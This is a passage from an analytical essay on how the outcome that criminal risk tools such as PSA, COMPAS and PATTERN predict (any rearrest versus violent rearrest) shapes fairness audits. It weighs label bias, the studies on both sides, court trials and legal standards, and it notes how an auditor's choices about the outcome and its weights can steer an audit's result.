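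For serious violence, Black and white people's shares of arrests don't differ significantly from their shares of offenders. For all violence, white people make up a significantly smaller share of arrests than of offenders. That gap is no longer significant when the comparison covers only crimes police knew about, so some of it may arise because victims report a smaller share of white offenders' crimes.

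This is good evidence against a large national bias in arrests of Black people for serious violence, but weaker evidence that no bias exists. The 95% confidence interval for the Black share of serious offenders runs from about 28% to 43%, so the Black share of arrests could be anywhere from 17% lower to 27% higher than the Black share of offenders.

Arrests for less serious violence are harder to check against the victim survey. Two-thirds of the arrests in Beck's comparison are for "other assault", which includes stalking, intimidation and hazing as well as minor attacks, and the survey doesn't measure several of these offenses. A broad definition of violence, such as the PSA's, therefore relies heavily on the arrests for which Beck's evidence is weakest.

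Violent arrest may not be a neutral measure for every group. Hispanic people accounted for 21.4% of arrests for serious violence but 15.5% of the offenders whom victims described. Victims couldn't tell whether the offender was Hispanic in 9% of incidents with one offender and 12% of those with several, so part of the gap may come from missed identifications. Audits that compare only Black and white people would not detect any bias that contributes to the rest of the gap.

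### Simulating offenses that never led to an arrest

Label bias affects a person's record as well as the outcome. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much it changes risk scores. They worked with court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, and calculated four tools' scores for 10,000 people. Their method has these steps:

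1. Match Black and white people of the same sex and age band (18 to 29, or 30 and over) who have similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense. Compare their scores.
2. Estimate arrest rates by age, sex and race. For drug use, drug selling and impaired driving, use a national survey in which people report their own conduct and arrests. For violence and property crime, use the victimization survey.
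3. Divide each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offenses. Subtract the arrests to find how many offenses are missing from the records.
4. Assign the missing offenses to people in the group at random, with a higher chance for those who already have an arrest for the same type of offense.
5. Match people again, this time on arrests and simulated offenses together, and compare their scores.

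Suppose a group of young Black men and a group of young white men each have 100 drug arrests, but 10% of the Black men's drug offenses lead to arrest, compared with 5% of the white men's. The method then estimates that the Black men committed 1,000 offenses and the white men 2,000. Among men with the same number of offenses, the Black men would have more arrests, so a tool that counts arrests would give them higher scores.

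The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than those of matched white people, in percentage points of each tool's scale.

| | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new-arrest score | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, violence score | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, the difference in new-arrest scores grows from 0.06 to 0.36 of a point. A difference of 0.36 is about what we would see if one in three Black people scored a point higher than white people with the same estimated offending. Zilka and colleagues also scored violence from 1 to 6 instead of using the flag, and the difference in those scores grows from about 0.04 to 0.23 of a point. They didn't report how many people would gain or lose a flag.

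The violence score is less affected, probably because it depends less on drug and driving arrests, where the survey found higher arrest rates for Black men than for white men. But pending charges and earlier convictions count toward the score even if they are for drugs. Changing the outcome to violent rearrest therefore doesn't remove label bias from the items a tool uses to predict it.

The results depend on national arrest rates applying to Harris County and on people answering surveys honestly. The victim survey lacked enough data on Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used white arrest rates for them. Their finding that the difference between Hispanic and white people changed little is therefore unreliable. The main simulation also assigns all of a group's estimated offenses to people who already have a record, although some offenders have never been arrested.

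Zilka and colleagues tested several of these choices. They assigned as little as 30% of the offenses to people with a record, changed how strongly past arrests predict hidden offenses, and counted past arrests over periods of 5 to 20 years. The difference between Black and white people depended more on the tool than on these settings. When they doubled the Black arrest rates, the difference rose to 8.5 points for the new-arrest score and 6.1 for the violence score. When they multiplied the rates by five, it rose to 14.2 and 9.7.

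The simulation included only larger racial differences in arrest rates, not smaller ones. A run with equal arrest rates would help show how much of the increase comes from unequal enforcement and how much from distributing hidden offenses partly at random. Without that run, the direction of the result is more convincing than its exact size. The simulation also adds offenses to people's past records and never tests predictions against future crime, so it can't show which outcome gives the fairer audit.

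### When an extra predictor makes a tool worse

Developers often assume that more information can only improve a prediction. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that this can fail when a tool predicts arrest but its users care about offending. In their linear case, developers should leave a predictor out if, among people who are alike on the tool's other items, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Writing $Y$ for offending, $Y'$ for arrest, $Z$ for the extra predictor and $X$ for the other items, the condition is that

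$$\text{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)$$

have opposite signs.

Suppose two men each have three arrests over the past ten years. One lives where police make an arrest for 30% of offenses, so his record suggests about 10 offenses, or one a year. The other lives where the rate is 10%, so his record suggests about 30 offenses, or three a year. If both men move halfway toward an average of two offenses a year, they will commit 1.5 and 2.5 offenses next year. At the same arrest rates, their expected numbers of arrests are 0.45 and 0.25. Adding neighborhood to the tool would therefore improve its prediction of arrests, but it would rank the first man as higher risk even though the second is expected to commit more offenses.

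The supplement to the published version, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), gives a simple formula for this error. If the neighborhood has no effect on behavior itself, its covariance with future behavior, given past arrests, is

$$-\alpha\gamma\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the neighborhood's effect on arrests, $\gamma$ is the effect of behavior on arrests, and $\delta$ measures how far behavior persists over time. If $\alpha$ is zero, the problem disappears. The case for violent arrest amounts to a claim that $\alpha$ is small for violence.

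In Memphis, though, an assault is less likely to lead to an arrest than in Nashville. The same algebra applies when $\alpha$ is negative. A tool that used city as an input could lower Memphis residents' scores for violent rearrest, even though the same arrest record suggests more past violence in Memphis than in Nashville.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but had to simulate who reoffended. Adding a marker for heavily policed areas made predictions of offending worse when people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data can't show which case is true. If arrests differ from offending only by random error, unrelated to any of the predictors, adding information does improve predictions.

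Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*. They found extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime, but few attempts to measure how much bias those differences create in risk tools. Zilka and colleagues' simulation is one such attempt.

### How far violent rearrest can be trusted

The low arrest rate for violence seriously distorts an audit even if the rate is the same for every group. Suppose 150 out of 1,000 people commit a violent crime and 20% of them are arrested for it. The audit records 30 people as violent recidivists and counts the other 120 as non-violent. If a tool flags 60% of the violent people, whether or not they are arrested, and 30% of everyone else, 26% of its flags are correct, but the audit reports a PPV of only 5%. The false negative rate is 40% either way, and the false positive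 rate rises from 30% to 34%. So although about nine in ten defendants with a violence flag in Bernalillo County had no new violent charge, some of them may still have committed a violent crime.

Police also have some choice about what counts as violence. Simple assaults made up 77% of the incidents in Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 data, and the share leading to an arrest ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. Some places require officers to make an arrest for domestic violence, while others leave it to their judgment. Agencies may also record similar incidents differently. The argument that officers have little discretion is stronger for robbery or murder than for simple assault.

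Limiting the outcome to serious crimes leaves few cases, as in Albuquerque, and arrest rates would still differ widely between robbery, rape and aggravated assault. A better approach is to report serious and minor violence separately, and to test how large a difference in arrest rates would overturn the audit's finding.

PATTERN shows how such a test could work. Its violent flags for men released in 2019 had a PPV of 36% for Black men and 27% for white men. For the true PPVs to be equal, Black men who committed violence would have to be a third more likely to be arrested for it than white men who did. The studies of police records found equal or lower arrest rates for Black offenders, so label bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless weapons offenses, which those studies don't cover, account for much of it.

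On PATTERN's general scale, flags were right less often for Black men. If police are more likely to arrest Black men for minor offenses such as drug use, the true gap would be wider than the measured one. Correcting for this label bias would then not remove the reversal between PATTERN's two outcomes and could make it larger.

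## What the choice of outcome does to decisions, and which outcome the law calls for

Changing the predicted outcome can change whom a court detains. Suppose one man has a 60% chance of a new arrest, nearly always for shoplifting, and a 3% chance of a violent one. Another has a 30% chance of a new arrest and a 20% chance of a violent one. If the court could detain only one of them, it would choose the first to prevent as many arrests as possible, or the second to prevent violence.

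### What equal detention would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much safety a court would give up by treating Black and white defendants more equally. They used ProPublica's data, with violent rearrest within two years as the outcome. They valued a detention rule $d$ by the formula

$$u(d,c)=E[Y\,d(X)]-c\,E[d(X)].$$

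$Y$ is 1 for someone who would commit a violent crime if released, and $d(X)$ is 1 if the rule detains a person with characteristics $X$. The constant $c$ is the average number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent to be worthwhile. If $c$ is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime.

The best rule by this formula detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$, regardless of race. If a court also wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different cut-off for each group. For example, the court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10% and Black defendants whose risk is at least 20%. It would then detain a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk.

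Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted their own model of violent rearrest without using race, and its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. They set every rule to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The rule that considered only safety detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no violent rearrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares three fairer rules with this safety-only rule.

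| Requirement | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The 9% increase is small in absolute terms. In ProPublica's smaller files, the violent recidivism rate is about 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Combined with the published detention rates, these figures imply that the safety-only rule would release roughly 60 future violent recidivists per 1,000 defendants. Equalizing detention rates would add five or six, because the court would jail 51 lower-risk people in place of 51 higher-risk ones.

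The sample probably makes the public-safety loss from equal detention rates look too large. The paper describes a sample that should include people with only non-violent rearrests, but it has just 3,377 defendants. ProPublica's larger violent table has 5,443 Black and white defendants, and the usual filters would remove only about 15% of them. The trimmed file of 4,020 people, which omits nearly everyone with only non-violent rearrests, should contain about 3,360 Black and white defendants, which is much closer to the paper's count. If Corbett-Davies and colleagues used that file, the racial gap in violent base rates was 8 or 9 percentage points instead of 5, and a wider gap generally increases the loss from equal detention rates.

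Corbett-Davies and colleagues also switched outcomes within their paper. They used violent rearrests to measure the harm from fairness constraints, but any rearrest to show that COMPAS scores were calibrated. Among people with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were rearrested for some offense. These rates are weak evidence of whether a score implies the same chance of violence for both groups.

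### A disagreement about what counts as accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the idea that making these tools fairer makes society less safe. They argue that courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, while developers use rearrest as a proxy because that is what the records contain. If arrests are racially biased, a fairness adjustment that makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest could make it better at predicting crime.

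They are right that harm measured in arrests can be no more reliable than the arrest data. Their argument is most persuasive for tools that predict any rearrest. Someone who is unlikely to hurt anybody may be very likely to have another drug arrest, and a tool that ranks him as high risk for that reason is not predicting what the judge needs to know.

They also point to research on "model multiplicity", the finding that developers can usually build several equally accurate models for the same task, some with smaller racial gaps than others. This limits what the theorem in the 2017 paper can establish, because the theorem compares fairer rules with the best possible rule, which is based on each person's true risk. A tool in use is less accurate than that rule, so a court may be able to replace it with one that is fairer and at least as accurate.

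But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's reply doesn't show that fairness adjustments would have left public safety in Broward County unharmed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used violent rearrest, and much of the reply's evidence about biased arrests concerns drugs and police stops. If the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's larger table truly committed violence at equal rates, Black offenders would have to be about 1.5 times as likely as white offenders to be arrested to explain the gap in rearrests. The studies of police records found that Black violent offenders were arrested at the same rate as white ones or a lower rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness adjustment could correct too much or too little, but they don't estimate how much correction data on violent arrests need.

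Their own experiment has more serious problems. Its main dataset of 60,789 scores mixes the COMPAS scales for failure to appear, general recidivism and violence in equal parts, so the results don't describe any one outcome. The data also don't record who reoffended, so the models learned to reproduce COMPAS's labels, and "accuracy" in the main comparison means agreement with COMPAS.

A second test used a smaller file that does record reoffending. About 35% of the people in it reoffended, which matches the corrected base rate for any rearrest and is far too high for violent reoffending alone. The table comes from the published counts for 1,244 people.

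| | Standard model | Model adjusted for equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 23 |
| Share of Black people flagged | 35% | 2% |
| Share of others flagged | 13% | 1% |
| Recidivists flagged, out of 441 | 210 | 20 |

The adjusted model made the groups nearly equal by flagging almost nobody. A court might have good reasons to release nearly everyone, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the fairness adjustment from the effect of flagging far fewer people. The 2017 paper avoided that problem by holding the number of detainees fixed.

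Another model, adjusted to bring error rates closer together, supports the reply better. The adjustment cut the number of flags from 431 to 219, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. The racial gap in false positive rates fell from 17 percentage points to 5, but the number of missed recidivists rose from 151 to 261. Whether that increase is a drawback depends on what those people did, and the outcome doesn't distinguish assault from shoplifting.

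### Release rules in New York City

A court can also consider violence without predicting it, by looking at the current charge. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues (2019) built a research tool that predicted any rearrest within two years for more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015 and sorted them into five risk levels. They then compared rules for deciding whom to detain, including some that applied only to people currently charged with a violent felony or domestic violence.

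| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Two highest risk levels | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Highest risk level only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Violent or domestic violence charge, any risk level | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Violent or domestic violence charge and two highest risk levels | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Picard and colleagues concluded that the last rule would halve detention and nearly remove the racial gap. This is promising for anyone who wants courts to focus on violence, but it doesn't show that predicting violent rearrest would be fairer, because every rule that used risk levels relied on the same prediction of any rearrest. A violent charge describes what police say someone has already done, and in New Mexico it only weakly predicted future violence.

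The figures for the last rule are also hard to reconcile with the others. According to the table, 15% of white defendants had a violent or domestic violence charge, and 13% had such a charge and were in the two highest risk levels. This would put 87% of white defendants with these charges in those levels, compared with 18% of all white defendants. So large a difference is implausible because the tool gives no extra points for a violent charge. Limiting detention by charge would reduce the number of people held, but the closeness of the 15% and 13% figures needs checking against the original data.

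A stricter version, limited to violent charges in the highest risk level, would detain only 3.1% of defendants. Its false positive rates were 2.4% for Black, 1.5% for Hispanic and 0.4% for white defendants. The rate for Black defendants was only 2 percentage points higher than the rate for white defendants, but it was six times as large.

The two-year outcome is poorly suited to decisions about pretrial detention. Of the people in the sample who had a new arrest within two years, only 36% had it before their case ended. Detaining the others until their cases ended wouldn't have prevented those arrests, except by changing what they did later. The Broward estimates have the same weakness, because they rest on the assumption that pretrial detention prevents two years of violence.

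### What happened when a court received the scores

Simulations assume that courts follow a rule. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what court officials do when they are given PSA scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of this kind.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of first court hearings to include the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. The court commissioner decided the other half without them. The commissioner could release someone on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that some people given cash bail also go free, because they can pay it. The commissioner could also order monitoring, drug testing or no contact with a victim.

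The scores changed decisions. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the commissioner released 45% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 on a signature bond when given the scores, and 58% without them. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%.

The changes in bail had no detectable effect on what people did next. About 28% of people in the half with scores had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two halves also did not differ significantly in new violent activity, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The summary doesn't give results by sex.

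The finding on violence is weaker evidence than the finding on new arrests in general. A trial would need about 1,000 hearings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction from a new-arrest rate of 27%. If the violent rate were 5%, as in New Mexico, it would need about 6,700 in each half to detect a one-fifth reduction. The summary doesn't give the number of hearings or the rates of violence, so readers can't tell how large an effect the trial could have missed.

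Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA separated people poorly by risk in Dane County. The other is that the type of bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, moving 13% of the people with a score of 5 from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than 1 in 100 of them. In that case, even a much better score for either outcome could have prevented little misconduct.

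Giving the commissioner the PSA didn't measurably widen or narrow existing racial disparities. The scores may still have had unequal error rates, because even a tool with unequal errors will have little effect on disparities if officials barely change their decisions.

Officials may also override a score in ways that favor some groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges followed a risk tool at first but relied on it less over time. Judges gave people under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older people with the same risk score. Such leniency could offset much of the heavy weight violence scales give to youth, and an audit of the scores alone would miss it.

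### Who decides what recidivism means

Many laws require a prediction of "risk" without defining the outcome to be predicted. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) points out that the First Step Act required a tool for federal prisons but did not define recidivism, set the cut-offs between risk levels or specify how to measure accuracy. Congress therefore left these policy decisions to the Attorney General, who passed them to the consultants who built PATTERN. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) describes how developers have to translate a broad worry about future crime into a precise question about data.

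Those choices soon affected who could leave prison. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Attorney General told the Bureau of Prisons to consider vulnerable inmates for home confinement, but not to give priority to anyone whose PATTERN level was above minimum. PATTERN assigns each inmate the higher of his levels on the violent and general scales. An inmate rated minimum on the violent scale would therefore lose priority if his chance of a non-violent arrest raised his general level to low, the next level up.

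### What the law means by danger

Pretrial detention needs an especially strong justification, because the court hasn't convicted the person of the current charge. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which allows federal judges to detain defendants if no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people and the community. The Court relied partly on the Act's limits, which restricted detention to people arrested for particularly serious crimes and required the government to prove its case at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence.

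This reasoning fits a prediction of serious violence much better than a prediction of any rearrest. A high chance of another arrest for trespassing would be a weak reason to call someone a danger to the community. But *Salerno* doesn't limit danger to violence, since the Act also allowed detention in serious drug cases. The Court also didn't say how likely a future crime has to be. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act lists factors for judges to consider, such as employment and criminal history. A judge has to weigh these together and can't decide the legal question from a single score.

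According to *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), some civil rights advocates would further limit eligibility for detention to a small subset of accused people, and would require a thorough hearing before detaining any of them. Under such a system, a general score could not by itself put anyone at risk of detention.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the event a tool predicts largely determines the racial disparity in its scores. She compares prediction to a mirror of the past, since an accurate model will predict more arrests for Black people if police arrested them more often in the data. Removing race from the inputs doesn't change this, and neither does returning to judges' intuition, which also draws on an unequal past.

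Mayson concludes that if serious crime is what matters, the system should predict serious crime. If the available data don't fairly represent serious crime, she argues, officials have no basis for predicting it and should not fall back on "any arrest" because it is easier to measure. In her view, officials can't justify coercion by citing a risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion.

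Mayson's test is hard to meet, and how hard depends on what counts as fair data. National comparisons of arrests with victims' reports give some support for using arrests for serious violence to compare Black and white people, but less for minor assaults or for Hispanic people. A strict reading of the test might rule out prediction in many local courts. Mayson accepts that possibility, but those courts would still need some other basis for deciding whom to release.

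At **sentencing**, courts have more freedom to consider general recidivism, because the person has been convicted and a sentence can serve several purposes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS. Eric Loomis's report rated him high risk on the scales for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The court held that such scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

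The warnings cover the company's secrecy about its method and concerns about how COMPAS classifies minority defendants. They don't require the report to include how often people with each label go on to have the outcome. A judge may therefore treat three "high" ratings as separate and equally serious, even though the outcomes overlap and some are much more common than others.

Equal protection law is unlikely to settle which outcome an audit should use. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a law isn't unconstitutional merely because it affects a larger share of one race. Unequal false positive rates can be relevant evidence, but they don't decide a case, whichever outcome the audit uses. Other rulings require the government to treat people in similar situations alike, but they don't settle what makes two people similar. Of the two men at the start of this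 section, one has a much higher chance of violence, and the other has a higher chance of any arrest.

### The case for predicting any rearrest

The arguments against predicting a general outcome are strongest when the decision is whether to jail someone, but predicting any rearrest has advantages for many other decisions.

The general outcome provides more cases to learn from. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who criticize that outcome, acknowledge that arrests for violence are more meaningful but harder to model because there are fewer of them. A small county that audited only violent rearrest could miss a large unfairness for years.

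Nonviolent crimes can also do serious harm. ProPublica used the FBI's list of violent crimes, which does not include burglary, fraud or drunk driving. Someone likely to drive drunk again may be a greater danger to strangers than someone likely to get into a minor fight, yet many definitions of violent crime would count only the fight. Nonviolent crimes are a legitimate concern for supervision after conviction.

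The strongest practical argument for predicting general recidivism is that it can help staff decide whom to offer services. Since the late 1970s, developers have designed many tools to identify needs as well as risks, so that staff can offer drug treatment, education or help finding work. A probation officer deciding whom to offer a drug program has good reason to care about another drug arrest. A mistake also does less harm here than in a decision about jail. In the formula from the Broward study, $c$ might be high for jail and very low for a voluntary job program, so a modest chance of rearrest would be enough to justify the offer.

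Mayson favors this kind of response and argues that risk assessment could be useful in a system that supported high-risk people instead of restraining them. That argument fails if the support is restraint in practice. Mandatory drug tests and frequent meetings give officers more chances to catch people breaking rules. If a tool sends more Black people into such supervision because of past drug policing, the supervision can lead to more arrests, which make the tool's predictions look accurate.

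### How an auditor could steer the result

The choice of outcome also gives an auditor room to get a preferred answer. The table compares the main options.

| Audit policy | What readers learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest only | Differences that show up even in small groups | Whether the errors concern violence or minor offenses |
| Violent rearrest only | How well flags match the most serious concern | Errors in small groups, and the effects of non-violent arrests on supervision |
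| Both outcomes | Whether a finding reverses | Which finding matters for the decision |
| One total weighted by severity | How the harm from different crimes adds up | How far the result depends on the weights |

With a single outcome, correct figures can support either side of an argument, as with PATTERN's opposite errors for Black men.

A developer could also design a tool that treats groups unequally but passes a calibration test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a case in which 20% of Black people and 20% of white people reoffend. The developer uses past arrests to divide Black people into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores past arrests for white people and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated because people with a score of 20% reoffend at that rate whether they are Black or white. But if a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%, it will detain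 only Black people. An outcome that leaves out one group's typical offenses could similarly hide high-risk people in that group.

Reporting both outcomes makes selective quotation harder, but it also doubles the number of results. An audit with two outcomes, five comparisons between groups and four measures involves 40 tests. Even with no real differences, about two would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who chose the main finding after seeing the results could pick one of those. Naming the main outcome and measure in advance would prevent this.

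Severity weights seem to avoid the choice by counting every new arrest but giving more weight to violence. In fact, they move the choice into the weights. In the earlier invented example, the general tool flagged 460 people in group A and 400 in group B. Each total included 70 people with a violent rearrest, but A's included 240 with only other rearrests and B's 120. If a violent rearrest counts $w$ times as much as another rearrest, the average harm per flag is

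$$\frac{70w+240}{460}\ \text{in A}, \qquad \frac{70w+120}{400}\ \text{in B}.$$

| Weight on a violent rearrest | Harm per flag, A | Harm per flag, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 3.57 | 3.80 |

The two averages are equal when $w$ is about 9.7. Flags in group B look less justified at lower weights, and flags in group A look less justified at higher ones. Reasonable people could defend a weight of 5 or 20, so an auditor who published only one total could determine which group appears over-flagged by choosing the weight.

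Publishing results for a range of weights would expose this. *Triage Score* does something similar with a randomized trial of the PSA in Utah, reporting its findings under several sets of values for the possible outcomes of a decision. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds across the values people dispute or only under those the auditor prefers.
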